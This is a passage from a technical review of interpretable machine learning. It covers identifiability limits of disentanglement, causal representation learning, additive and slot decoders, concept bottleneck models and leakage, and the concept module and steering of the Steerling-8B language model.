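The theorem covers only independent latent variables, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem holds even with infinite data, but doesn't account for the structure that real generative processes may have. For example, most pictures of cubes don't come from a process that first scrambles size and colour. A training method can therefore succeed if it has an inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions over others) that matches the process that made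 the data.

### Twelve thousand models without labels

In the same 2018 paper, Locatello and colleagues tested whether the methods of the time had such a bias. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple pictures, using the beta-VAE and five related methods. They tried six penalty strengths for each method and 50 random starting points for each strength. Every model had ten latent variables and the same network design. They then used the true factors, which the models had never received, to calculate six disentanglement scores.

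On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. A run with a poor setting and a lucky starting point often scored higher than a run with a good setting and an unlucky one.

Reconstruction error and the other measures that need no labels didn't reliably pick out the runs that had turned out well by luck. Locatello and colleagues also chose settings using one labelled dataset and compared the resulting models with randomly chosen ones. On the same dataset and with the same score, the chosen settings did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the score was different too.

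The penalties did make the sampled latent values less correlated. However, researchers usually treat the encoder's means as the representation, and with most methods the means became more correlated as the penalty grew. The more disentangled models also did not reliably need fewer labelled examples to learn to predict the factors. Locatello and colleagues did not test whether these models were easier to interpret.

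This experiment used small autoencoders, but the theorem doesn't depend on the type of network. A newer model with independent latent variables and an unrestricted decoder has the same problem.

### Labels, pairs and changing conditions

Labels are the most direct remedy. If some pictures are labelled with the object's true size, a training penalty can rule out $u$ because $u$ also varies with colour. But labels settle only the labelled factors. If only the shape is labelled, the model can still mix the object's colour with the background's colour. Section 6 covers models trained with labels.

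Pairs of pictures can replace some of the labels. Moran and Aragam describe methods that use pairs of pictures that share some factors, such as one cube photographed against two backgrounds. A variable that mixes the cube's colour with the background's would change between the two pictures, so training can separate what changed from what didn't. But if the cube's shape and colour stay the same in every pair, the pairs provide no evidence for separating shape from colour.

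Another approach is to record an additional variable, such as the time or place each picture was taken. Suppose pictures come from two factories. Size and colour both have variance 1 in the first, while in the second size has variance 4 and colour still has variance 1. Size and colour are independent within each factory. In the first factory $u$ and $v$ are also independent, but in the second they have a covariance of $(1 - 4)/2 = -1.5$. Requiring independence within each factory therefore rules out the rotation. It wouldn't if both factors had variance 4 in the second factory, because the covariance would again be zero. For nonlinear decoders, theorems of this kind show that the latent variables can be recovered up to a linear mixture, or one by one under stronger conditions.

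Clusters in the latent variables can sometimes make the further variable unnecessary. Moran and Aragam, one of whom worked on this result, report that a mixture of distinct bell curves identifies the latent variables up to order, scale and shift if the decoder is invertible and consists of linear pieces, as many neural networks do. Valenti and Bacciu also used mixtures for their codes in Section 3, but they used labels to place the bell curves. A factor such as position may have no clusters. If all the factors follow one round bell curve, the rotation is possible again.

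### Experiments on the factors themselves

Researchers in causal representation learning try to recover both the latent variables and the causal relations between them. They often rely on interventions. So far that term has meant setting a variable inside a trained model, but here it means changing a factor in the process that produces the data, such as by dimming a lamp or switching off a gene.

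Observation alone doesn't determine the direction of causation. Any joint distribution of two variables can be written as $p(z_1)\,p(z_2 \mid z_1)$ or as $p(z_2)\,p(z_1 \mid z_2)$, so the same data fit both a model in which $z_1$ causes $z_2$ and one in which the reverse is true.

An experiment can break this tie. Let $z_1$ have variance 1 and let $z_2$ equal $z_1$ plus noise with variance 1. The inverse of their covariance matrix, called the precision matrix, is the first matrix below. The second is the precision matrix after an experiment raises the variance of $z_1$ to 4, and the third after an experiment cuts the link and gives $z_2$ its own independent variation with variance 1:

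$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first experiment changes a single entry, so the difference from the original matrix has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of one row. The difference for the second experiment has rank two. A linear decoder scrambles the entries but preserves the rank, so a researcher who sees only the scrambled data can still tell that the first experiment acted on a variable that none of the others cause. Repeating this step gives the order of the remaining variables.

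Moran and Aragam report that Squires and colleagues proved a version of this idea in 2023. With a linear decoder and linear causal relations, one perfect intervention on each latent variable is enough to recover the causal graph. Recovery is impossible in general without at least one intervention per variable. Buchholz and colleagues extended the recovery result to nonlinear decoders with normally distributed latent variables, and showed that each variable can also be recovered separately. Some results that don't assume linear causal relations require two perfect interventions on each variable.

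A perfect intervention affects one variable and cuts all the influences on it. Many real experiments fall short of this. A drug may only weaken an influence. According to the theorems that Moran and Aragam review, such experiments can identify which variables are upstream of which, but can identify the direct links only if the graph is also sparse. An intervention may also affect more than one variable. For example, dimming a lamp may change an object's apparent colour as well as its brightness. Moran and Aragam leave open how far looser changes, such as data from different places or times, can replace experiments.

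### Decoders that add up separate pictures

Designers who have only ordinary pictures can restrict the decoder instead. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, study decoders that compute one image from each block of latent variables and add the images together:

$$f(z) = \sum_{B} f^{(B)}(z_B)$$

Here $z_B$ is a block, such as the position of one ball, and $f^{(B)}$ draws only that ball.

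To see why this can prevent a rotation, suppose that one pixel's brightness is $s^2$. In the rotated variables, this is $(u^2 - 2uv + v^2)/2$. No function of $u$ alone plus a function of $v$ alone can produce the term $uv$, so an additive decoder that uses $u$ and $v$ can't reproduce this pixel correctly. But if the brightness is $s$, it equals $u/\sqrt{2} - v/\sqrt{2}$, which is such a sum, so the rotation goes undetected. The same happens if every pixel depends on $s^2 + c^2$, which equals $u^2 + v^2$.

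The theorem therefore requires the true decoder to be "sufficiently nonlinear". Across the pixels, the first and second derivatives of all the block decoders must be linearly independent, so that the product terms can't cancel everywhere. With two blocks of one variable each, this requires at least four pixel values, and even a small picture has thousands. Lachapelle and colleagues compare the variety that an additive decoder needs across pixels with the variety that another theorem needs across recorded conditions, such as time or place. That theorem requires at least five different conditions for two latent variables.

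The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, the right number of latent variables, possible latent values that form one connected region, and block decoders that never produce the same image for two different values. Under these assumptions, each learned block corresponds to exactly one true block, even if the blocks are correlated. The decoder also produces the correct image when values that the individual blocks took during training appear in new combinations.

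Lachapelle and colleagues tested this on pictures of two moving balls. In one dataset the balls moved only up and down, and the training pictures never showed both in the upper half. The table shows how well the learned blocks matched the true ones, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Pictures | Additive decoder | Ordinary decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical movement, combinations seen in training | 91.5 | 70.6 |
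| Vertical movement, both balls in the upper half | 89.5 | 73.7 |
| Movement in both directions, independent positions | 92.2 | 53.9 |
| Movement in both directions, dependent positions | 99.9 | 78.1 |

Both decoders reconstructed the training pictures with very small errors, so reconstruction quality alone would not have shown which one had separated the balls.

The assumption that a picture is the sum of two separate images, one for each ball, fails when one ball hides part of the other. Lachapelle and colleagues removed all such pictures from the datasets where the balls move in both directions. Scores also fell when the possible positions formed disconnected regions, because a block can then represent one ball in the first region and the other ball in the second.

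An additive decoder also does little to separate the properties of one object. The cube's colour affects only the pixels that its shape covers, so the image is not a sum of a colour term and a shape term. A designer can put both properties in the same block, but the theorem then allows them to be mixed in any way.

### Decoders where each pixel depends on one object

*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gives each object a slot and makes two assumptions about how the slots produce a picture. The first, compositionality, is that a small change to the latent variables can affect each pixel through at most one slot. Which slot affects a given pixel can differ from picture to picture, so objects can move.

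The second assumption, irreducibility, prevents a slot from containing two unrelated things. Suppose a slot holds two numbers, a cube's position and its colour. Both numbers affect both halves of the cube, so each half depends on two numbers. The whole cube also depends on only two, fewer than the 2 + 2 it would depend on if the halves were independent. The halves therefore share information and belong to one object. If one number affected only the left half and the other only the right, the whole would depend on 1 + 1 = 2 numbers, and the halves would count as separate objects. Formally, each count is the rank of a matrix of derivatives, and an object is irreducible if it can't be split into two parts whose ranks add up to the rank of the whole.

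If both assumptions hold, a model that reconstructs perfectly and has a compositional decoder must assign exactly one object to each slot. If a slot drew parts of two objects, too few latent numbers would be left for the rest of the scene, unless some pixels depended on several slots, which can't happen with a compositional decoder. The proof doesn't assume that the objects are independent, but it requires the model to have exactly as many latent numbers as the scene has factors.

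Existing slot models don't meet that last condition. Brady and colleagues trained Slot Attention and two other models on scenes whose objects each had five factors, using 16 numbers for each slot. Models with lower reconstruction error and less overlap between the slots' effects tended to separate the objects better, as the theory predicts. But the slots also contained information about other objects, which the decoders presumably ignored. With this form of leakage, someone could work out the ball's colour from the cube's slot, although changing that slot might not affect the ball.

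Compositionality fails for glass and mirrors, where one pixel can show two objects, and at the edge where one object covers another. Slot Attention's decoder doesn't strictly satisfy the assumptions of either theorem. Each slot's weight at a pixel depends on the other slots' mask scores, so the decoder isn't additive, and several slots can affect the same pixel. The proofs help explain why slots often separate objects, but they don't guarantee that the slots in a particular trained model do.

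Brady and colleagues also assume that every combination of slot values can occur. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) extends their theorem to training data with only some of the combinations, but notes that a model that infers the correct slots for those may not do so for the rest. For that, the encoder and decoder must also treat an object the same way in new combinations.

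### Discrete codes as a practical shortcut

All these theorems assume unlimited data and no reconstruction error. Moran and Aragam write that researchers know little about what happens when data is limited or the assumptions are slightly wrong, and that there is no general method for training such models. In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues looked instead for an inductive bias that works in practice, without a theoretical guarantee.

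Hsu and colleagues' autoencoder allows each latent variable only a few values, which it learns during training. The encoder produces a number for each variable, and the model rounds it to the nearest permitted value. With two latent variables and five values each, the model builds 25 codes from only ten numbers. Changing one of these numbers during training changes the code of every picture that uses it, which encourages the decoder to give each value the same meaning wherever it appears. Hsu and colleagues also use unusually strong weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small and favours simple functions.

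Rounding alone doesn't make the model identifiable. If all 25 codes are equally common, any reshuffling of them has the same distribution, and a flexible decoder can undo it. There are about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ reshufflings, of which only 28,800 keep the two factors separate. The method relies on weight decay to favor those, and in the tests it needed both rounding and weight decay. Hsu and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that the simplest mapping from the codes to the data will be the true one, or close to it.

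On Shapes3D, a dataset of artificial pictures, the quantised autoencoder scored 0.99 out of 1 for modularity, meaning that almost every active latent variable carried information about only one factor. Its compactness score was lower than that of an established method, 0.53 against 0.62, because it spread single factors over several variables. Modularity probably matters more than compactness to a person reading the variables, since a variable that mixes several factors is harder to interpret than a factor spread over several variables.

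The conjecture would fail if a different set of factors gave an equally simple description. For example, a designer might want one variable for the object's brightness and another for the background's. Average brightness and contrast describe the same pictures about as simply, and nothing in the method favours the designer's choice.

### Why independence is the wrong target

Much of the early work on disentanglement looked for statistically independent variables. This can't work for correlated factors such as skin and hair colour (Section 2), because favouring independence leads to the wrong variables.

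Suppose skin darkness and hair darkness each follow a standard bell curve, with a correlation of 0.6. Their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, have variances of 1.6 and 0.4 and a covariance of zero. After rescaling, these are two independent standard bell curves, as an ordinary variational autoencoder's prior requires. The model can match this prior perfectly with "overall darkness" and "contrast between hair and skin", but not with separate variables for skin darkness and hair darkness, which are correlated.

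Objects have the same problem. In an example from Brady and colleagues, a coffee cup in a picture makes a table more likely to be there too, even though the two are separate objects. They therefore define separate objects by how the picture depends on the latent variables, not by how often the objects appear together.

Moran and Aragam describe another replacement for independence, requiring only that every combination of factor values can occur. Dark skin with light hair, for example, may be rare but not absent. This resembles Besserve and colleagues' definition of a module in Section 2. If the possible values of two factors fill a square, rotating it by 45 degrees produces a diamond, which lacks the combinations at the corners of the surrounding square. The requirement therefore rules out the rotation even when the factors are correlated. It doesn't help when some combinations never occur,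 such as when every red object in the data is a cube.

### A recovered factor still has no name

Even the strongest of these theorems guarantee recovery of the factors only up to their order and an invertible change to each one. For example, the fourth latent variable might equal $-s^3$, where $s$ is the object's size. This variable depends only on size, but an object of size 2 has the value −8, and nothing in the model labels the variable "size". To identify it, a person has to increase the variable and watch the object shrink, or compare its values with a few labelled pictures. The theorem makes this much easier because each variable corresponds to a single factor instead of a mixture.

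The right name may still be unclear. Moran and Aragam point out that principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most, produces well-defined variables that often have no clear interpretation. Even "size" can mean physical size, file size or the size of a population. They conclude that meaning depends on context, so researchers usually need labels or records of how they collected the data.

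Zhang and colleagues trained one of the reviewed models on measurements from cells in which experimenters had activated particular genes. The model learns which latent variable each activation affects, so a biologist can interpret and name a variable by looking at the genes that act on it.

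## How does a language model predict through named concepts?

Designers can also choose the names before training and train one variable to match each name, which requires labelled data. But a variable can match its label almost perfectly and still carry other information.

### From classifiers to generators

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues trained classifiers that work in two steps. One network predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape. A second network predicts the species from those concepts alone. These models did about as well as ordinary classifiers at identifying birds and grading osteoarthritis.

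If the model misjudges the beak, an expert can correct that one value, and the second network then predicts the species again. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that carefully choosing which concepts to correct could reduce errors more than tenfold compared with the usual procedure, with the same number of corrections. Concepts are often correlated, so a corrected wing colour may also be evidence about the tail. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes versions of these models that represent the correlations with a joint bell curve over all the concepts.

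The list of concepts limits accuracy. If the list omits leg colour, the second network can't separate two species that differ only in that feature. Some classifiers therefore have a side channel, which *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes as additional information that reaches the prediction alongside the concepts.

Generators need such a channel even more, because "red", "cube" and "grey background" don't determine the cube's position or the lighting. Aya Ismail and colleagues added one in their concept bottleneck generative models of 2024:

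$$x \rightarrow (c, u) \rightarrow y$$

Here $x$ is the input, $c$ the labelled concepts, $u$ the unlabelled channel and $y$ the output. A training penalty pushes the vectors in $u$ towards right angles with the concept vectors, so that $u$ and $c$ hold different information. But the concepts are no longer a strict bottleneck, since information can also reach $y$ through $u$.

### The concept module of Steerling-8B

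Ismail later led the architecture of Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it around 33,732 named concepts.

Steerling is a diffusion model for text. During training, a program replaces random tokens with a mask and the model learns to restore them. To write, the model starts from a block of 64 masks, fills them in and moves on to the next block. At each position the transformer layers produce a vector $h$ of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model would score every possible token directly from $h$, but Steerling first splits $h$ into three parts:

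$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$$

Each known concept $i$ has a learned vector $K_i$, which is the same in every text, and an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1, which a small network computes from $h$. The 101,196 unknown concepts work the same way but have no labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is what remains of $h$. The finished model uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones at each position.

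The last layer is linear. It scores a token $y$ by multiplying $\bar h$ by that token's own vector $W_y$, so the score splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = s_k + s_u + s_\varepsilon$$

Here $s_k$ is the contribution of the known concepts, calculated by multiplying $\hat k$ by $W_y$. The contributions of the unknown concepts, $s_u$, and of the residual, $s_\varepsilon$, are calculated in the same way.

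Suppose the model is filling the gap in "a red ___ on a grey background" and these are the contributions to the score of "cube":

| Part | Activation | Effect on "cube" at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept "solid geometry" | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Known concept "interior design" | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Unknown concepts | | | 0.7 |
| Residual | | | 0.3 |
| Score | | | 2.6 |

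Setting "solid geometry" to zero and leaving the other parts unchanged lowers the score for "cube" by exactly 1.8, to 0.8. This makes "cube" about six times less likely relative to a token that the concept doesn't affect, because $e^{1.8}$ is about 6.

Madsen and colleagues summarise such a breakdown with a metric they call concept contribution:

$$\frac{|s_k| + |s_u|}{|s_k| + |s_u| + |s_\varepsilon|}$$

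In the example, the known (named) concepts contribute 1.6 and the unknown concepts 0.7, so the metric is (1.6 + 0.7) / 2.6, or about 88%. The known concepts alone account for 1.6 / 2.6, or about 62%. If the known concepts contributed nothing and the unknown concepts contributed 2.3, the metric would still be 88%. Steerling averaged 87.6% before its final round of instruction training and 89.3% after it, but these averages don't show how much of each prediction goes through known concepts.

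A concept is usually defined as a variable paired with a description that a person can read, and Madsen and colleagues use this definition too. The unknown concepts don't meet it, because they have no descriptions until somebody writes them after training.

### Four training losses

Steerling's training minimises the sum of four losses. The language-modelling loss measures how well the model restores masked tokens from $\bar h$, and the other three determine what goes into the three parts.

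The concept loss compares the activations with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage, not to a token, so the program first computes the probability that the concept appears at least once among the passage's masked tokens:

$$k^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The loss for that concept is then 0.45 if the passage has the label and 1.02 if it doesn't.

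After training, the average concept loss was 0.002. This low figure is hard to interpret because almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage, and a model gets a low loss on those by always giving them a low probability. If a passage has about eight labels, as the output of Guide Labs' labelling network suggests, a model that gave every concept the same probability of 8 in 33,732 would have an average loss of about 0.0022.

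The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to supply everything in $h$ that the named concepts don't explain. This shrinks the residual and so raises the concept contribution, but it doesn't make the representation more readable. Madsen and colleagues compared two ways of storing the unknown concepts' vectors in a smaller model. The concept contribution was about 0.90 in the larger version and about 0.80 in the compressed version, although the named concepts matched their labels equally well in both.

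The independence loss penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts so that they don't duplicate each other. Madsen and colleagues consider linear independence sufficient because the last layer is linear, but the loss can miss other kinds of overlap. For example, if a number in the known part is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and a number in the unknown part is its square, their covariance is zero even though the first determines the second. The measured dependence also rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training, so the two parts overlapped more in the final model.

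### Where 33,732 labels come from

Guide Labs used language models to label a trillion tokens, since no team could do it by hand. One model gave 44 million passages, most of them one or two paragraphs long, a total of about 500 million short tags. A clustering program sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 groups. Guide Labs discarded about 17,000 incoherent groups, had the model name the rest and merged near-duplicates. About 33,600 of the resulting labels are topics. The others cover tone, references to demographic groups and a few categories relevant to AI alignment. A smaller network then learned to assign the labels and applied them to 11 billion passages.

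Another model rated a sample of these assignments from 1 to 5, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present, and the average was 2.94. A variable named "solid geometry" is therefore trained on many passages that are only moderately related to solid geometry. Section 8 covers a study in which people found the names themselves reasonable.

The known concept alignment metric tests how a concept's vector affects the output. It takes the tokens whose scores the vector raises most, and a judge model rates how well they fit the concept's name. After instruction training, Steerling averaged 3.81 out of 5, where a score of 4 means most of the tokens fit, with minor noise. No loss in ordinary training directly rewards this match, so the score is better evidence than the concept loss that the vectors roughly represent the concepts they are named for.

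### Leakage

Suppose a classifier has to tell red cubes from red balls but has only one concept, "red". It can learn to give red cubes the value 0.9 and red balls 0.8. Both round to "red", so the concept predictions look perfect, but the second network can work out the shape from the difference. This is leakage, and *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

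$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

Here $y$ is the answer, $\hat c$ is the exact concept value, $c$ is the rounded value, and $H$ is the remaining uncertainty. If cubes and balls are equally common, knowing only that the object is red leaves one bit of uncertainty about its shape. The exact value removes that uncertainty, so it leaks one bit.

A person can no longer read 0.8 as an 80% chance that the object is red, which *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) identifies as the central problem. Corrections also become unreliable, because an expert who raises the value to 0.9 when the ball is plainly red would change the answer to "cube".

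*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage of information about the answer from leakage of information about other concepts, and treats channels that bypass the concepts as a direct route for task information. Leakage is always possible. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an input as generated by concepts and "nuisances", which differ only in that the concepts are labelled.

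Leakage usually helps the model predict, so accuracy scores don't reveal it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) recommends training one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's concept values. If the second does better, the values contain information that the labels don't.

Rounding every value to 0 or 1 removes the leak in the example, but it doesn't prevent leakage in every case. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that leakage may occur whatever form the concept values take. They also show that making the concept variables uncorrelated doesn't fully prevent it. Still, they see a use for unrounded values, which can point to concepts missing from the list. In the example, the gap between 0.9 and 0.8 would suggest adding "shape".

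Another defence is to change how the second network learns. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three options. In independent training, the second network learns from the true concept labels, so it doesn't learn to use signals hidden in the predicted values. In sequential and joint training, it learns from the predicted values, and researchers have found leakage with both.

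Steerling uses a partial version of independent training called teacher forcing. At each training step, with some probability, the program replaces the predicted known part $\hat k$ with the one that the labels imply. When it does, the language-modelling loss can't train the concept activations to carry extra information. Guide Labs lowered the probability from 1 to 0.5 during the main training run and to 0 during mid-training, a shorter run that followed. It had to reach 0 eventually because new text has no labels. At 0, this protection is gone, and only the concept loss keeps the activations matched to their labels.

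Dependence between the known and unknown parts rose sharply in the last third of the main run. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to heavier masking and greater reliance on predicted concepts. None of their four metrics would detect leakage between two named concepts.

### Five conditions for an interpretable model

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training produces explanations that meet five conditions:

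1. Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement: the explanation predicts what an intervention will do before anyone carries it out.
3. Validity: training has prepared the model for that kind of intervention.
4. Interpretation: each variable's description correctly says what the variable encodes.
5. Coverage: the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

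Agreement has a precise form. If $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in a token's score and $\hat\Delta \ell_y$ is the predicted one, they may differ by no more than a tolerance $\xi$:

$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat\Delta \ell_y| \le \xi$$

Agreement and validity together are a stricter version of the requirement that an explanation be faithful. Leakage can break the fourth condition even when the first three hold. In Madsen and colleagues' example, a variable labelled "sports" also encodes gender. The explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the variable, but that person doesn't know they are also changing the gender information it encodes.

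They base their case against post-hoc interpretation on these conditions. They accept that post-hoc methods can succeed, but argue that nothing in ordinary training guarantees it. For example, a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it, as with the motion and colour directions in Section 2. Sparse autoencoders find different features when training starts from different random numbers. Madsen and colleagues also cite a 2026 result in which random baselines matched trained autoencoders on some tests, including editing the model's behaviour.

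They also object to common ways of finding out which input words mattered. Gradients measure the effect of a tiny change, but people usually want to know what would happen if the word were removed. Replacing the word with zeros gives the model an input it has never encountered. Steerling saw masks in place of words throughout its training, so replacing a word with a mask avoids this problem. But the method it uses averages gradients along a straight line from the mask's vector to the word's vector. Training covers the ends of that line but not the points between them, so the method only partly meets the validity condition.

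Their most fundamental objection is that two equally accurate models can have contradictory explanations, so even a faithful explanation may describe something that arose by chance in training. Steerling uses the same concept list in every training run, so its explanations always draw on the same concepts. However, two runs could still give the same concept different contributions to the same word.

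Researchers who use post-hoc methods can reply that the objection to probes applies only to work that relies on probes alone. Bau and colleagues tested whether a model uses certain groups of channels by switching them off, and windows and curtains disappeared from the generated images. Such interventions can mislead (see Section 2), but researchers can check for that. Post-hoc methods can also find things that nobody thought to label, and they work on existing models, whereas Guide Labs' approach requires training a new one.

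I think this reply is largely right. Even in Steerling, unknown concepts outnumber named ones three to one, and the only way to learn what the unknown ones mean is to study them after training.

### What an exact sum leaves open

The parts of the score always add up exactly to the total because the residual is defined as the remainder. If a faulty module gave the known concepts a contribution of 10 to "cube" instead of 1.6, the residual would become −8.1 and the total would still be 2.6. An exact sum therefore doesn't show that the concepts are right. Whether they are right depends on the size of the residual and the quality of the labels.

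The three parts always add up to $h$, so removing the module from the finished model and passing $h$ straight to the last layer would produce the same text. For the same reason, setting "solid geometry" to zero changes the score only if the program keeps the residual at its old value. A recalculated residual would restore the missing 1.8. The named variables therefore meet the nativeness condition only in a weak sense. They did shape the model during training, when the program sometimes dropped the residual and sometimes replaced the predicted concepts with labelled ones.

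The model also needs the residual. When Madsen and colleagues left it out of a smaller model, the concept contribution was 100% by construction, but this smaller model predicted text much worse from the start of training and never caught up.

Even with a small residual, the same $h$ can have several decompositions. The known and unknown concepts together have 134,928 vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so most of them must overlap, although Madsen and colleagues write that the module avoids superposition because each concept has its own vector. For example, the three directions from Section 1 are 120 degrees apart and add up to zero, so activations of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 give the same total as 0.8, 0.3 and 0, even though the third concept is absent only in the second set. The labels and the limit on active concepts narrow the choice, but you can't tell from the sum which set is right.

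The explanation also begins only once the concept activations have been computed. It shows that "solid geometry" added 1.8 because its activation was 0.9, but not why the activation was 0.9. That value comes from the transformer layers, which are as opaque as those of any other language model and contain most of the parameters. The concept module contains about 4%. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

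### Steering

Guide Labs' main method steers the model towards a concept by changing its hidden states. The program rescales the concept's vector to length 1 and adds a multiple of it to the hidden state at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onwards. The later layers process the altered state before it reaches the concept module, so the exact sum can't be used to predict the result. The sum does suggest a simple alternative, which is to raise or lower one concept's activation.

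The program chooses the multiple for each concept so that the vector's largest direct effect on any token's score equals a fixed target. For example, if one unit of the vector raises the score of its most affected token by 0.5 and the target is 5, the multiple is 10.

To suppress a concept, the program adds a negative multiple of the concept's vector and also lowers the scores of tokens that the concept favours. It leaves the other tokens alone because subtraction can raise their scores. This happened to unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" when Madsen and colleagues simply subtracted a concept about academic and commercial publishing. The concept's vector had been lowering those tokens' scores, which could not be guessed from its label.

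The steering test used 72 randomly chosen concepts. A judge model gave each continuation two ratings from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, which is low if either is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after the main run | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept described in the prompt, after the main run | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
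| Steering, after the main run | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After the main run, steering made the concept more prominent than prompting did, but the text was much worse. About a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, never became active in the module, however strong the steering. Madsen and colleagues explain that the model's training had not included added concept vectors. These interventions did not meet the third of their own conditions for a valid intervention.

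Mid-training included four short additional phases, which used about 400 million tokens with a label on each token instead of each passage. In these phases, the program added concept vectors as it does in steering. One loss rewarded the module for activating the added concept, and another rewarded the model for producing words typical of that concept. A high activation during steering is weak evidence that the text expresses the concept, because training taught the module to respond to the added vector itself.

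In a shorter test run, these phases raised the combined score from 1.088 to 1.189. Most of the gain was in quality, which rose from 0.989 to 1.139, while the concept score rose only from 1.208 to 1.244. In the full run, steering reached 1.148, just below the 1.156 that prompting achieved before mid-training. The results don't include a prompting score from after mid-training, which might also have improved. So steering through the model's own concept vectors works, but these results don't show that it works better than prompting.

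### Adding a bottleneck to a finished generator

Designers can also insert a concept layer after training. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) does this for existing generators to avoid the cost of training new ones. The method cuts a generator into an early part $g_1$ and a late part $g_2$, and places a small autoencoder $f$ between them:

$$g_2 \circ f \circ g_1$$

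The autoencoder converts the values $w$ at the cut into concepts and returns a reconstruction $w'$, which $g_2$ uses to generate the image. Training updates the autoencoder but leaves the generator's weights frozen, and it needs no real images with concept labels. The concept controller, a version that takes even less compute, steers the generator without being built into it.

The autoencoder meets the nativeness condition more fully than Steerling's module does, because $g_2$ receives the reconstruction instead of the original values. If the autoencoder loses information about the cube's edges, the picture gets visibly worse. In Steerling, the residual would carry the lost information, so the text wouldn't change.

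Steerling does better on agreement because only a linear layer follows its concept module, so we can calculate how much a concept adds to a word's score. In the image generator, a change from "red" to "green" passes through all the layers of $g_2$, so we can't calculate its effect on a pixel by adding up contributions. Placing the concept layer later makes its effects easier to calculate but leaves more of the network before it without named parts.

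## Can modules be trained throughout a network rather than at one layer?

Each concept layer in Section 6 sits at one point in a network, and nobody can interpret the layers that compute its concepts. To make those layers interpretable too, researchers have to shape the whole network during training. They have tried splitting each layer into small experts, penalising the connections between groups of units, controlling which data can change which weights, and setting almost all the weights to zero.

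### A quarter of a million small experts

In a mixture-of-experts model (Section 1), each expert is a small MLP block, and a layer's output is the weighted sum of the few experts that the router picks:

$$y = \sum_j \omega_j f_j(x)$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector, $f_j(x)$ is the output of expert $j$, and $\omega_j$ is the expert's weight, which is zero for every expert the router does not select.

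If a layer has only eight experts, each has to deal with many unrelated topics. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, gave every layer 262,144 experts in the hope that each would specialise in one concept. Storing that many separate experts takes too much memory. PEER, an earlier design, would need 4.3 billion weights per layer for a million experts with one unit each. Monet instead stores 512 input halves and 512 output halves, and every pairing of the two counts as an expert:

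$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

The input half $U_i$ takes the token's vector as input, $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the output half $V_j$ produces the result. The constants $b_i$ and $c_j$ belong to the input and output halves, respectively. The router scores the halves separately and multiplies their weights to get the pair's weight. Another version of Monet splits each expert lengthwise but pairs the halves the same way.

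Some of the resulting experts seem to have a clear topic. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, one expert responds most strongly to the names of US states and another to chemical formulas. But the labels aren't always convincing. Of the ten examples that Park and colleagues list for an expert labelled "Bay Areas", seven are the word "Water" in names such as "El Paso Water", and El Paso is not near a bay.

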